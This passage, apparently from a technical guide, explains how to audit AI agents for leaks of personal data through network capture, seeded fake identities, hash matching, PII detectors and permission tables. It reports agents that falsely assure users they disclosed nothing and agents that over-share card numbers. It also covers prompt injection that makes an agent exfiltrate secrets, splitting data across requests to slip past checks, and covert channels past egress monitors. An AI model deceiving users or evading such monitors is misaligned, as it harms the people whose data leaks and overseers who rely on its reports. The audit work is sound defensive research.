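She can replace each sensitive value with a keyed hash, a fingerprint that nobody can compute without a secret key. Equal values have equal fingerprints, so she can still show that the number given to the agent is the one that reached the third host. An ordinary hash offers less protection, because an attacker could hash every possible passport number and look for a match. Once she has confirmed a result, she usually needs only the host, time, data type and fingerprint, and can delete the full requests within days.

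Interception also prevents the tool from checking the airline's real certificate, which leaves that check to the proxy. If a tester switches off the proxy's checks to get rid of an error message, an attacker between the proxy and the airline could impersonate the airline unnoticed. Anyone who has the test authority's private key can also impersonate any website to a machine that trusts the authority. The tester should create a new authority for each project, install it only on the test machine, and remove it afterwards.

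Monitoring employees' agents raises legal questions that a test with invented data mostly avoids. Under European data protection law, an employer needs a legal basis for processing personal data and may keep the data only as long as necessary. The UK Information Commissioner's Office, in its guidance on monitoring workers, also expects employers to explain the monitoring to staff and to assess its effects beforehand if it is likely to pose a high risk. It considers consent usually a poor legal basis, since workers may not feel free to refuse. In its advice on decrypting web traffic at work, France's regulator, the CNIL, accepts the practice for security purposes but asks employers to inform staff, restrict administrators' access and keep few records.

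These duties also apply to an employer who records traffic without decrypting it. Zhang and colleagues guessed people's occupations, from 12 broad categories, based on which agents they consulted. For 49 real participants, the correct category was among the top three guesses 69.1% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Decrypted traffic adds data about people outside the company, such as the senders of emails that an agent reads, and the employer may have no practical way to inform them.

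## Finding personal data in captured traffic

A tester who can read an agent's requests still has to find the personal data in them. Ordinary requests are full of timestamps, order numbers and random codes, many of which look like passport or telephone numbers. If the tester supplied the data, she knows which values to search for. A company that monitors real users often doesn't know the values in advance and has to judge from format and context whether a value is personal data.

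### A test with an invented person

The controlled test comes from audits of phone apps and marketing emails. For *ReCon*, Ren, Rao and colleagues (2015) reset phones to factory settings, entered unique login details into the 100 most popular free apps on each of three operating systems, and searched the decrypted traffic for those details. For *I never signed up for this!*, Englehardt, Han and Narayanan (2018) joined mailing lists with a different email address for each sender. They used a simulated mail program to open the 12,618 emails that arrived, then searched the resulting requests for those addresses. About 29% of the emails sent the recipient's address to at least one third party. The later audit of AI browser assistants by Vekaria and colleagues is related to this work.

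A tester can adapt the method to an agent as follows:

1. Invent a person with a name, email address, telephone number, date of birth and passport number that appear nowhere else. The values need a valid format, or a web form may reject them. The email address can contain a long random string.
2. Record a baseline run of the chosen tasks on a fresh virtual machine, without this person's data. If a task cannot run without personal data, use a second invented person.
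3. Run the same tasks again with the first person's data. Include tasks that need the data and tasks that don't.
4. Search every outbound request for every value. The search should cover web addresses, headers, cookies and bodies, as well as name lookups.
5. For each match, record the host, the time, the task, the field and the form in which the value appeared.

The choice of tasks affects what the test can find. When Ren and colleagues used 100 Android apps by hand, 15 of the apps sent user identifiers such as names or email addresses without encryption, and seven sent login details. The same apps sent neither when an automated program performed about 10,000 actions in each. Such programs rarely produce a valid login, so the apps had no such data to leak. An agent that receives arbitrary test prompts may likewise never handle the passport number. The tester should write tasks in which a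 real user would supply the data or have the agent read it. For bookings, she should use a test system or stop before payment, because false passport details on a real ticket can cause trouble for her and the airline.

The baseline shows which hosts the agent contacts anyway. It can also reveal data that a tool has altered beyond recognition. *PrivacyProxy* (2017) describes two earlier tools, Privacy Oracle and Agrigento, that changed an app's inputs and looked for corresponding changes in its traffic. To do this with an agent, the tester changes the passport number and keeps everything else the same, including the account. If an unreadable field in a request changes when the passport number changes, and only then, it probably depends on that number.

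Differences between runs can have other causes. Englehardt and colleagues considered such comparisons hard to apply to their emails because senders often ran A/B tests, which show different versions to different people. An agent can vary even more, since it may word a search differently each time. If a field takes one of two values at random in each run, and there are three runs for each of two passport numbers, there is a 1 in 32 chance that the field will seem to follow the passport number perfectly. If the traffic contains 200 such fields, about six will do so. With six runs for each number, the chance falls to 1 in 2,048, and the expected number of misleading fields falls to about 0.1.

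### Decoding and matching

A plain text search misses many leaks. In the email audit, 77 of the 902 senders leaked the recipient's address as plain text, but 100 leaked a hash of it computed with MD5, a widely used function. The tester therefore has to decode any data whose encoding can be reversed. Hashes can't be decoded, so she has to compute the hashes of the personal data in advance and search the traffic for them.

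The analyst first decompresses each request, often from gzip, then uses the structure of the content to split it into fields. Common formats such as JSON and XML give each value a name. Fields may themselves be encoded. URL encoding writes the @ in an email address as %40, and Base64 represents any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Both can be decoded without a key. Since one encoding can contain another, the analyst's program repeats these steps until nothing changes or it reaches a set depth, and searches the result for personal data after every step.

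The same date or telephone number can also appear in several notations. A birthday on 4 March 1991 might become 1991-03-04, 04/03/1991 or 03/04/1991, and a telephone number can have spaces, a country code or a leading zero. The program can remove spaces and punctuation from both the seeded and the captured telephone numbers before comparing them. For dates, generating every notation of the seeded value is easier than guessing whether 04/03 in a request means 4 March or 3 April. The tester can avoid this ambiguity by giving the invented person a birthday after the 12th of the month.

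A hash can't be decoded, but anyone who knows the original value can compute its hash and search the traffic for it. Englehardt and colleagues hashed each address with every sequence of up to three functions from a set of 24, which gives 24 + 24² + 24³ = 14,424 hashes per address. They then undid up to three layers of encoding on each value in the traffic and checked after each layer whether the result matched one of these hashes.

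Only three hash functions, MD5, SHA-1 and SHA-256, were in frequent use. This makes sense if companies hash addresses to match them with each other's records, because the match works only when both use the same function. A short list of functions would therefore catch most leaks of this type. However, a capital letter or a trailing space changes the whole hash, so the tester should also hash the usual variants of each value.

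This lookup fails if the sender mixes in a secret value, called a salt, before hashing. Ren and colleagues did not search for salted hashes, which is partly why they describe their counts as conservative. Comparing runs may still help, because the same passport number hashed with the same salt produces the same hash.

In the travel example, suppose the proxy has recorded a request to the third host, with a body that the tester's program decompresses into JSON. Field `c` contains Base64 text that decodes to the invented traveller's email address. Field `d` contains her passport number without its usual spacing. A third field contains a 64-character string that matches the SHA-256 hash of the lower-case email address. When the tester repeats the booking with a second invented traveller, the same fields contain the corresponding values for that traveller. The tester now has strong evidence that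 the email address and passport number reached this host, but can't tell from it whether the host was allowed to have them.

### Matches that occur by chance

A short value can appear in traffic by accident. If a search compares a value with N positions in random data, and the probability of a match at each position is p, then

expected chance matches = N × p.

| Seeded value | Positions searched | Expected chance matches |
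|---|---|---|
| Five-digit postcode | 1 million random digits | 10 |
| Nine-digit passport number | 1 million random digits | 0.001 |
| Random 64-bit token | 1 billion | 0.00000000005 |

A postcode match alone is therefore almost no evidence of exfiltration. The token, which could be the random part of the invented email address, has about a 5 in 100 billion chance of appearing by accident (10⁹ ÷ 2⁶⁴). Searching for many hashes at once also adds little risk of a false match. If each of the 14,424 hashes is at least 128 bits long, the expected number of chance matches in a billion positions is below 10⁻²⁵.

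Real traffic isn't random, so the formula can greatly underestimate accidental matches for some values. Many programs record the time as the number of seconds since the start of 1970. For about 28 hours on 6 and 7 October 2026, every such timestamp begins with 17913, so a tester who had seeded 17913 as a postcode would find it throughout traffic captured in that period. The baseline run would reveal the problem only if she recorded it during the same hours. She should choose values that do not resemble timestamps, and count a short value only when a longer one from the same person appears in the same request.

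A match too long to be a coincidence proves only that the request contained the value. For instance, an agent that uses a hosted model normally sends the whole conversation to the model's provider, so every seeded value in the conversation will appear in those requests.

### Data that nobody planted

With real users, a monitor can look for data in a recognisable format, compare traffic with records the company wants to protect, or use a trained model to recognise names and addresses.

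The oldest approach is to search for patterns, such as an @ followed by a domain, or two letters followed by seven digits. This works well for email addresses, which few other things resemble, but badly for passport numbers. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) notes that hand-written rules can both flag too much and miss unfamiliar formats. ("PII" stands for personally identifiable information.) It also reports that a popular test dataset labels the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number, although nothing in the sentence mentions a passport.

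Nearby words can resolve many such cases. In prose, the word "passport" may come just before the number. In a request, the field name can identify the number if it is `passport_number`, but not if it is `d`, as in the travel example. A rule that requires a context word will raise fewer false alarms but miss any request whose developer chose short or misleading names.

Some numbers contain a check digit, which lets a program reject most random numbers. Payment cards use the Luhn checksum. The program doubles every second digit, starting with the one to the left of the last digit, and subtracts 9 from any result above 9. It then adds up all the digits, and the number passes if the total is a multiple of 10. For any first 15 digits, exactly one final digit works, so one in ten random 16-digit order numbers would also pass. The checksum therefore helps discard candidates but cannot confirm a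 leak. It also discards card numbers with masked or mistyped digits, so Hsu and Berlin flag candidates from context and leave checksums to a later step.

A company can compare traffic with its own customer records instead of guessing which values are personal data. It stores a keyed hash of each protected value, so the monitor doesn't need a readable copy of the database, then hashes each candidate value from the traffic with the same key and looks for a match. This finds exact copies, whatever the field's name, but misses altered values and people not in the records, such as the sender of an email that the agent reads.

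Exact matching also produces false alarms when the database is large. If the database holds the nine-digit passport numbers of a million customers, a random nine-digit number has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching one of them, so a million random numbers would produce about 1,000 false matches. To reduce these, the company can require a second value from the same record, such as the date of birth. If each request contained one random number and one random date from the past 80 years, the date would match the same customer's date of birth about once in 29,000 cases, and the expected number of false matches would fall to about 0.03. This rule would miss a request that contained only the passport number.

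Names and street addresses have no fixed format, so detecting them usually requires a model. *Mind the Gap* (Zafar and Nowaczyk, 2026) tested widely available tools on 560 messy texts with typos, abbreviations, missing punctuation or mixed languages. The table shows the share of items found by Presidio and Qwen2.5-3B. Presidio is Microsoft's open-source detector, which combines patterns with a language-processing model, and Qwen2.5-3B is a small general language model.

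| Type of data | Presidio | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 95.1% | 77.7% |
| Locations | 45.7% | 47.1% |
| Email addresses | 95.2% | 93.8% |
| Telephone numbers | 76.3% | 100% |
| Card numbers | 70.0% | 54.3% |
| US social security numbers | 100% | 92.2% |

Some of these misses matter less for finding leaks than for classifying data. Qwen labelled nearly half of the card numbers as social security numbers, and in one example it counted a city as part of a street address. A monitor that looks for any personal data would raise an alarm in both cases. The location figures may also understate performance, because a program had invented many of the city names, such as "Salaston". But *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) also found that Presidio detected only 52% to 62% of locations, so the weakness seems real.

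Presidio has more trouble with incomplete or disguised data. In *REDACT* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, it found 2% of partial mentions and 7% of obfuscated ones. It found only 7% of the most sensitive items, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A company that can't afford to run large models on all its traffic may therefore still find them worth using on a small number of suspicious requests.

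False alarms are harder to measure. *GLiNER2-PII* (2026), which presents a competing model, reports that OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a publicly downloadable model, found between 64% and 67% of the personal data in legal and medical texts, but only about a quarter of what it flagged was correct. In a separate test of 100 samples in *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026), dates made up 44.5% of the filter's false alarms. This could be a serious problem in network traffic, where almost every request contains a date or time.

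Scores for detecting personal data depend heavily on the test dataset. In *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026), an evaluation on 32 datasets, the same model scored 0.855 on one collection of invented personal data and 0.559 on another, where 1 is perfect. OpenAI's own *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026) reports that many apparent errors came from wrong labels, because the dataset had either missed personal data or labelled harmless text as personal. Hsu and Berlin relabelled one dataset with stricter definitions and rejected between 59% and 86% of the positive examples in five categories. Two other language models reviewed a sample of these rejections and agreed with only 68% and 72% of them, so the new labels are also open to dispute.

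Hsu and Berlin's detector, built at Cisco, is small enough to scan all traffic and pass suspicious items to a slower model. In their own comparison with larger detectors, it found the largest share of personal data in 11 of 14 cases using their labels, and in nine using the original labels. They chose its alarm threshold by running it on 100,000 real chatbot conversations and limiting the share it flagged. Such conversations are a better guide to setting a monitor's threshold than a benchmark in which nearly every text contains personal data. A company could go further and set the threshold using its own agents' harmless requests.

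Most of these results come from messages and documents, not captured requests. Ren and colleagues, however, trained a classifier on more than 72,000 recorded network exchanges from phone apps. It learned which fields tend to contain personal data, so it did not need to be given the values, and it was 98.1% accurate for the vast majority of the traffic in their dataset. Phone apps often send the same kind of request to the same tracking companies, which makes the fields easier to learn. A classifier may do worse with an agent that composes a new request for each task.

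### Leaks spread over several requests

A search that examines one request at a time can miss data that an agent sends in parts. Lan and colleagues tested this in Silent Egress by asking a small language model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, to summarise a web page that contained a planted instruction to send secret data from the agent's context to an outside server. They varied where the instruction appeared on the page, whether the agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and whether the instruction asked for one transfer or several smaller ones. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for a total of 480 runs.

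The agent contacted the outside server in 423 runs (88.1%, which the paper's summary gives as about 0.89). In 95% of these, the agent's final reply looked harmless, so a check of the reply alone would have missed the leak. The agent never contacted the server in 120 further runs with harmless pages, which gave it no reason to do so. This result does not show how often a content search would wrongly flag ordinary requests.

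The share of runs in which sensitive data appeared in the first outgoing request measures how visible the leaks were. It was 96.7% when the agent sent everything at once and 26.3% when it spread the data out, a relative fall of 73%. Part of this fall occurred because the longer instructions often failed. The agent sent something to the server in about 99% of the runs with a single transfer but only 77% of those with several. Among the runs in which it sent something, the share with sensitive data in the first request fell from about 97% to 34%, or by roughly 65%.

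Even this figure is uncertain. Lan and colleagues report that when data was spread across requests, sensitive data appeared within the first three requests in 15.8% of runs. By their definition, this share cannot be lower than the 26.3% for the first request alone. The experiment makes it plausible that spreading data weakens a check on single requests, but doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much.

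The tests of content filters are also hard to interpret. No data reached the server in 30 runs with a filter that blocked suspicious words, and the same was true with a filter that blocked random-looking text. But the agent also attempted a transfer less often, in 23.3% of runs with the first filter and 0% with the second, compared with 100% without a filter. A filter that acts on finished requests should not change how often the agent attempts a transfer. The researchers suggest that the model avoids random-looking text when such monitoring is active, but they do not explain how the model would detect the monitoring. The setup also favoured the attacker, because the secret was in plain view of the model, which had only minimal instructions.

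Lan and colleagues propose correlating requests across a session. To do this with seeded data, the monitor records which parts of each value have appeared in traffic to each destination, and raises an alarm when those parts together cover most of the value. Different hosts can have the same owner, so the monitor should also combine the records of all destinations, including name lookups.

Short parts match by chance much more often than whole values. Suppose the monitor looks for a nine-digit passport number as three groups of three digits. If a host receives 200 random digits in a session, each group has about an 18% chance of appearing, and all three appear in about 0.6% of such sessions. If the host receives 10,000 digits, all three will almost certainly appear. Session-level matching is therefore most useful for hosts that receive little data and for long seeded values. Half of a 64-bit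 token, for example, would appear by chance about 0.2 times per billion positions. The monitor can also reduce false alarms by requiring the parts to arrive in order or in the same field.

*Caught in the Act(ivation)* proposes a way to detect leaks that does not depend on exact matches. A trained model compares each of the agent's replies with the real secret and 16 decoys, and estimates a score for how strongly the reply points to the real one. The monitor adds up these scores over the conversation. In 50 artificial conversations, the total caught slow leaks that checks on individual replies missed. The monitor still needs ordinary matching, because even a reply containing the complete secret can add at most log₂ 17, or about 4.1 bits, to the total. The experiment did not cover data in tool calls, where most of the leaks in *Silent Egress* occurred.

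### What matching cannot find

Content matching works only if the data stays in a form the monitor can recognise. An agent that writes "she turns forty next spring" has revealed something about a date of birth without sending the date. A language model reading the request might detect this, but a search for the seeded date would miss it.

An agent can even disclose a fact through a choice. In *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman et al., 2026), agents learned a private fact on one website and then completed a task on another. The user had told them not to reveal personal details. In one example, the agent learned that the user belonged to a trade union and then had to register the user for a community event, either through the union or without naming any organisation. Agents that had read about the membership registered through the union in 90.3% of sessions.

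The study ran 9,760 sessions with six models. Agents that knew a private fact revealed it through their choices in 61.1% of sessions, and in 34.5% of the leaking sessions the agent falsely assured the user in its final reply that it had disclosed nothing. Searching the traffic for personal data may not reveal such a leak, because the request contains only an option that the website offered to everyone. The researchers could detect the leak because they varied the private fact and included runs in which the agent did not know it. A tester can do the same with her invented people. If the agent's choices change with the fact she varies, they reveal that fact.

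TLS interception removes only the outer layer of encryption, so if a tool has encrypted the passport number with its own key, the tester sees what looks like random data. She can flag such data as unusual, but compressed files and login tokens look similar. Comparing runs won't help if the tool adds fresh randomness each time. Unless she can capture the data before the tool encrypts it, she should report the field as she would a connection she could not decrypt.

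A sender can also hide data in an apparently ordinary message. If the destination is on the approved list and the visible text is harmless, neither a host list nor a content search will flag the message. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a monitor that tries to limit how much hidden data a message can carry, whether or not the monitor can recognise the data.

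The monitor rewrites each outgoing text in a standard form, which removes variation that could carry a hidden message. It then estimates how many bits the text could still conceal and counts them against a budget for that destination. When the budget runs out, it delays or blocks further suspicious messages. It treats images and audio similarly unless a trusted program has signed them, because Metere considers it infeasible to tell harmless media from disguised data by content alone.

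In Metere's tests with 15 hiding methods, the monitor reduced the remaining capacity for hidden data to zero for every method except one, which it limited to a stated bound. Metere works for the company behind the monitor and also chose the methods, so independent attackers might find others. Some of the monitor's rewriting changes wording or image quality, which could matter in a contract or a medical scan. Testers using such a monitor should keep a copy of each original message, since the rewritten version may no longer contain the evidence.

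No monitor of this kind can reduce the capacity to zero, because an agent can always convey one bit by sending a message or staying silent. Metere aims to make the theft of a key or a customer record too slow to be useful. Personal data can be much smaller than a key. A nine-digit passport number contains about 30 bits (log₂ 10⁹), while a typical encryption key has at least 128, so a budget that makes a 128-bit key take a month to leak could let a passport number out in about a week.

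## Deciding whether a transfer was permitted

A passport number sent to an airline and one sent to an analytics company look the same in a search of the traffic. Whether either transfer is a leak depends on who had permission to receive the number, and for what purpose.

### A transfer record and a rule

The tester can fill in a transfer record for each piece of personal data she finds, listing the type of data, the recipient, the purpose, the user's request, the time and the sending process. The capture supplies the data type, the host and the time. A monitor in the operating system can supply the process, and the test script contains the user's request. The tester has to infer the purpose from clues such as the network request's path, its field names and the stage of the task, so the purpose is often the least certain entry.

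The tester should record the recipient as a company rather than a host, because users agree to share data with companies and have rarely heard of their hosts. Public databases of web trackers link many hosts to their owners. A host on a rented server may be traceable only to the cloud provider, in which case the tester should record the recipient as unidentified.

She then compares the record with a table of authorised transfers. For a given user request, let

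A(d, r, p) = 1 if data type d may go to recipient r for purpose p, and 0 if it may not.

A transfer is permitted if its entry in the table is 1 and a violation if its entry is 0. It is unresolved if it has no entry, or if the tester doesn't know the recipient or the purpose. A company that blocks traffic may treat unresolved transfers as forbidden, but a tester should look for an explanation before she reports a leak. The time matters if permission depends on an earlier step, such as the traveller confirming that she wants the ticket. The process does not affect whether the transfer was permitted, but it helps identify the tool responsible.

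The entries can come from the user's request, the supplier's contract and privacy policy, and the company's own rules. The tester should write them before the test, because once she has seen the traffic, she can easily think of a reason why a recipient might have needed the data.

*ToolPrivacyBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar table to judge agents that carry out business tasks. In its healthcare example, the tools for registration and prescriptions may receive a patient's symptoms, but the payment tool may not. The paper's standard is minimum-necessary disclosure, which lets a tool receive a fact only if its stated role requires it.

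People do not always agree on what a tool needs. Two annotators following the same written guidelines independently relabelled 21,994 pairs of facts and tools from this collection. They agreed on 93.1% of the pairs and disagreed on about 1,500. A tester should expect a supplier to challenge some of her entries too.

The definition in *AgentRaft* also permits data that the user meant to share, whether or not the recipient needs it:

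over-exposed data = (sent \ (necessary ∪ intended)) ∩ retrieved.

The two standards differ if a traveller tells the agent to send the airline her whole itinerary. This is excessive under minimum-necessary disclosure but allowed under the formula, because she asked for it. The formula is closer to the meaning of exfiltration, which depends on what the user or operator has authorised. However, its last term, "retrieved", covers only data that a tool fetched, such as the contents of a file. A tester should also include what the user typed. Otherwise the tester would have to ignore a passport number that the traveller entered herself.

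### Three requests from the travel agent

Suppose the traveller asks for a seat on a morning flight and lets the agent read her calendar to find a free day. The tester captures three outgoing requests that contain personal data.

| | Booking | Remark | Third host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data type | Name, email address, passport number | Reason for travel: a hospital appointment | Email address, passport number |
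| Recipient | Airline | Airline | Unidentified |
| Purpose | Issuing the ticket | None apparent | Unknown |
| User's request | A seat on a morning flight | The same | The same |
| Time | 10:02:14 | 10:02:15 | 10:02:15 |
| Process | Server that runs `book_flight` | The same | The same |
| Result | Permitted | Excessive | Unresolved |

The booking matches the table of authorised transfers, because the airline needs these details to issue the ticket.

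The remark went to the same airline, but the airline doesn't need to know why she is travelling. The agent found the appointment in her calendar and copied it into a free-text field. If she had asked for a wheelchair, the airline might have needed some information about her health, so the tester can't judge the remark without seeing her request.

The table has no entry for the third host, so the tester should find out who owns it and ask the supplier for the terms that cover the transfer. If the traveller accepted those terms when booking, the transfer was permitted. If the supplier can't show any authorisation, the tester can report the transfer as exfiltration to an undeclared recipient.

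### Finding the tool responsible

If each tool server runs as a separate process, preferably in its own container, an operating-system monitor can trace a connection to one server. This may still leave several possible tools, because `search_flights` and `book_flight` could belong to the same server. A tool can also pass its data to a shared background program, which then makes the connection.

Timing can narrow the choice. Suppose a background service contacts the third host about once a minute, at random. The probability that one of its requests falls within two seconds after a given tool call is 1 − e^(−2/60), or about 3.3%. If a request follows the call to `book_flight` this closely in each of three runs, coincidence is an unlikely explanation, because the probability of three such matches by chance is about 1 in 28,000. But another process triggered by a successful booking, such as the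 harness reporting usage statistics, would produce the same pattern, and a tool that stores data and sends it ten minutes later would not produce it.

The destination helps identify which tool made a transfer if it appears in the code or settings of only one tool. Two tools built with the same analytics library may contact the same host, so the host's name alone often does not distinguish them.

A stronger test is to repeat the task with one tool disabled. If the transfer normally occurs in 90% of runs, three runs without it would happen by chance 0.1% of the time. If it normally occurs in 30% of runs, even ten runs without it would happen by chance 2.8% of the time. The tester therefore needs to know how often the transfer normally occurs before choosing the number of runs.

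Disabling `book_flight` also prevents the booking and everything that normally follows it, so if the transfer stops, it could have come from the tool's code or from another program that acts after a booking. The tester can tell which by replacing the tool with a stub that accepts the same inputs and returns a plausible confirmation without contacting anyone. If the transfer continues with the stub in place, something else is sending the data. If it stops, the tool's code is the likely source, provided the agent otherwise behaved the same way.

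She can also call the real tool without the model. If the passport number still reaches the third host, the model did not need to request the transfer. This works only if she can run the tool herself. With a hosted agent, she can at most compare tasks that seem to need the tool with tasks that don't.

When none of these methods identifies the tool, the tester can still report that the passport number left the travel agent's machine and reached a particular host, and that she doesn't know which tool sent it. The traffic is sufficient evidence that the host received the number. The supplier will need to find the tool to fix the problem.

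### Checking transfers against a privacy policy

Writing an authorisation table by hand takes time. Zheng, Chen and Hu, in *AudAgent*, describe a program that derives one from a privacy policy and checks an agent against it while the agent runs. AudAgent works in four steps:

1. **Turn the policy into rules.** Four language models read the policy separately. Each lists the types of data that the policy covers and, for each type, how the company collects it, why it uses it, who may receive it and how long it may keep it. AudAgent retains an item if at least three models found it.
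2. **Label the data.** AudAgent reads the web requests between the harness, the model and the tools. The detector Presidio finds items such as email addresses. AudAgent then records whether each item came directly from the user, whether the task used it, which tool received it and how much time has passed since its collection.
3. **Reconcile the terms.** A policy may mention "contact information" where Presidio has found an email address. AudAgent uses a graph of categories to establish that one includes the other. A second graph links companies to roles, such as search provider or advertiser.
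4. **Check the rules as state machines.** Each data type in the policy has a small state machine whose states represent collection, use and disclosure. The machine moves to the next state only if the labels match the policy. If it can't move, AudAgent reports a violation and can block the request.

Suppose the travel agent's policy says that the supplier collects email addresses from users, uses them for bookings and shares them with airlines. The state machine moves to "collected" when the traveller enters her address, to "used" when the agent starts the booking, and to "disclosed" when the address goes to an airline. It has no valid move if the address goes to an advertiser. AudAgent also reports any detected data type that the policy doesn't mention.

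The voting in step 1 is meant to correct individual misreadings. If each of M models judges an item correctly with probability α, and m of them say that it belongs in the policy, then

P(item belongs) = 1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − α) ÷ α)^(2m − M)).

With α = 0.8 and three votes out of four, the formula gives 0.94. It assumes that the models err independently and that, before the vote, an item is equally likely to belong or not. Models may well misread the same vague sentence in the same way, in which case a third vote adds less.

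Voting can also discard a correct reading. Only DeepSeek identified temporary chats as a category in OpenAI's policy, because the policy mentions them only in its section on retention. With a threshold of three votes, AudAgent would drop that category. Agreement was lowest for Google's Gemini policy, where only 12 of the 20 categories that Claude listed received three votes.

### How AudAgent performed

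In one demonstration of AudAgent, a user asked an agent to look up more information about a friend and save his contact details. Anthropic's policy allowed the agent to process the friend's email address, but the user had added a rule against sending it to outside tools. AudAgent detected the address in a call to a web search tool. This shows that AudAgent can apply a user's own rules, but one task is too few to estimate a detection rate.

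Zheng and colleagues also tested agents built on four models, using an invented US social security number. The user asked each agent to search the web for the number, then to save it to a file. The save tool was a disguised web search tool. All four agents refused to search. When asked to save the number, the GPT-4o agent refused, the DeepSeek agent warned the user and asked for confirmation, and the Claude and Gemini agents went ahead.

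None of the four companies' policies explicitly protected social security numbers. AudAgent blocked the transfers because its developers had added a rule that forbids collecting or disclosing these numbers. That rule would also stop a tax agent from preparing returns. The experiment provides little evidence about whether the models could recognise a deceptive tool, since the save request did not show where the number would go.

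Detecting the data was harder. AudAgent found 75% of the personal data in 100 prompts from one collection and 52% in 100 samples from another. Its labels were correct 86% of the time in the first set and 64% in the second. The researchers prove that data which passes AudAgent's checks complies with the policy, but the proof assumes that AudAgent detects all the sensitive data the policy covers. Because it missed up to about half of the data in these tests, a run without alarms is much weaker evidence of compliance than it would be if that assumption held.

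AudAgent added 0.12 to 0.51 seconds to a task for the three agents that could complete it, plus 3.7 seconds when AudAgent first started. This delay is unlikely to bother someone waiting for a flight booking.

The larger problem is the policy itself, because AudAgent checks the agent's behavior against it. A supplier whose policy reserves the right to share data with "service providers" can share a great deal without triggering an alarm, and in these tests AudAgent typically classed the receiving tools as service providers. If the policy is out of date or omits a recipient that the user accepted elsewhere, a permitted transfer can trigger an alarm.

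AudAgent also simplifies purposes, reducing the six in OpenAI's policy to two labels, "relevant" and "irrelevant". It labels data as relevant if the data appears later in the task, including in a tool call. Sending a passport number to an unnecessary tool could therefore cause the number to be labeled relevant. The check on purposes would then miss the transfer, though the check on recipients might still catch it.

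Finally, AudAgent can only check activity it can observe. It assumes that the harness runs on the user's machine and that tools do nothing with the data except return a response. It identifies the recipient by the name of the tool the agent called. If hidden code in `book_flight` sent the passport number to a third host, AudAgent would still record `book_flight` as the recipient and might approve the transfer. A tester could reduce this problem by applying the same rules to her network capture and listing the company that received the data, instead of the tool, as the recipient.

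### Over-sharing through declared tools

An agent can use only declared tools and still send too much data. *AgentRaft* tested this by building four agents from real tools, with 121 functions in total. The researchers mapped which functions could pass data to each other and found 608 chains that began by reading data and ended by sending it to someone. For each chain, they wrote five requests asking the agent to share only certain fields. A panel of three language models then decided whether any other fields in the transfer were necessary.

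In one example, a user asked an agent to email the date and amount of a payment to an auditor. The agent also sent the card number and its security code. Since the user had named the auditor as the recipient, a check of the destination alone would have allowed the email.

The agents over-shared in 1,158 of the 3,035 requests (38%) and at least once in 347 of the 608 chains (57%). If every request had the same independent 38% chance of over-sharing, about 91% of the chains would have included at least one case. The problem was therefore concentrated in certain combinations of tools, where about two-thirds of the requests led to over-sharing. A tester will probably learn more from trying many combinations once than from repeating one combination many times.

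The study also reports that 65% of the transmitted fields were excessive. This figure counts only requests in which the agent over-shared, so it does not apply to agents' transfers in general. Commercial agents may behave differently from the four in the study. The researchers could not test commercial products because they had no access to the internal records their method needs.

ToolPrivacyBench covers more agents and a wider range of tasks. Of its 2,150 cases, 1,150 are invented business workflows and 1,000 are adapted from existing tests of tool use. None involves planted instructions or tampered tools. Hu and colleagues ran nine agents with simulated business systems that recorded what each tool received, then compared the records with the authorisation table for each case.

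Their basic measure is

over-disclosure rate = forbidden disclosures made ÷ forbidden disclosures possible.

If four of a patient's details should be withheld from a ticketing tool and the agent sends it two of them, the rate for that call is 50%. Across the study, the rate was 51% for tickets and 35% for handoffs, which are messages that pass a case to another team. Both often have free-text fields, where an agent can easily paste a summary of all the information it has.

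An agent that sends nothing never breaks a disclosure rule, so the researchers also measured whether each agent finished the task and gave each tool the facts it needed. On the invented workflows, the nine agents scored between 92 and 98 out of 100 on this measure. On an index of over-disclosure, where 0 is best, they scored between 19 and 28. This index is the average of five overlapping rates, so a score of 28 does not mean that the agent leaked 28% of the data. The agents had not seen the authorisation tables, so some of the over-disclosure might disappear if the user told them which details each tool was allowed to receive.

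*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, describes a joint test that the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea ran in 2026. The test covered 12 ordinary tasks, including one in which the agent books a flight, pays for it and adds it to a calendar. Each institute built its own test environment and ran the same three agents. For each task, the researchers wrote 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria, such as whether an email contained an access key. A language model then checked the agent's actions against these criteria.

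None of the three agents was both correct and safe on every task. The agents often completed a task but looked up unnecessary information or sent data to the wrong people. Twelve tasks are too few to estimate how often this happens in normal use, but the result is consistent with the larger studies' finding that success at a task is poor evidence of careful data handling.

The institutes marked a safety criterion as "not applicable" if the agent never reached the relevant step. For example, if an agent fails to write an email, the test cannot show whether it would have included private data. A tester should treat a failed booking the same way. If the travel agent stops before it needs the passport number, the absence of a leak is little evidence of how it would handle the number.

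### Data acquired and data sent

Some agents collect far more data than they send. Suppose the travel agent opens the traveller's entire mailbox to find her frequent-flyer number and sends the airline only that number. The transfer contains nothing excessive, but the agent has read years of private messages.

Two of Baek and colleagues' five risk categories cover this. One is for agents that retrieve, keep or expose more information than a task requires, as a mailbox search might. The other is for agents that open records or systems unrelated to the task, such as a colleague's personnel file when booking a flight.

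The tester should keep separate lists of what the agent acquired and what it sent. For the first list, she has to search incoming responses as well as outgoing requests, because the messages arrive from the mail server. Data that the agent acquired but did not send to another recipient in the captured requests still increases the harm that a later mistake or planted instruction could cause.

The distinction is less clear if the agent uses a hosted model, because the provider receives the messages as soon as the agent reads them. The tester needs an entry for the provider in her authorisation table. A traveller who agreed to let the provider process her booking may not have expected it to receive her whole mailbox.

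### Why a list of approved hosts is not enough

A list of approved hosts would block the transfer to the third host but allow the remark about the hospital appointment, because the airline is on the list. Such a list could have allowed the blind copies from postmark-mcp and the project uploaded to GitHub in the Mitiga demonstration for the same reason.

The tester can set limits on what each type of request may contain. For the travel agent, these could be:

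| Request to the airline | Allowed | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Flight search | Airports, dates, number of passengers | Name, email address, passport number |
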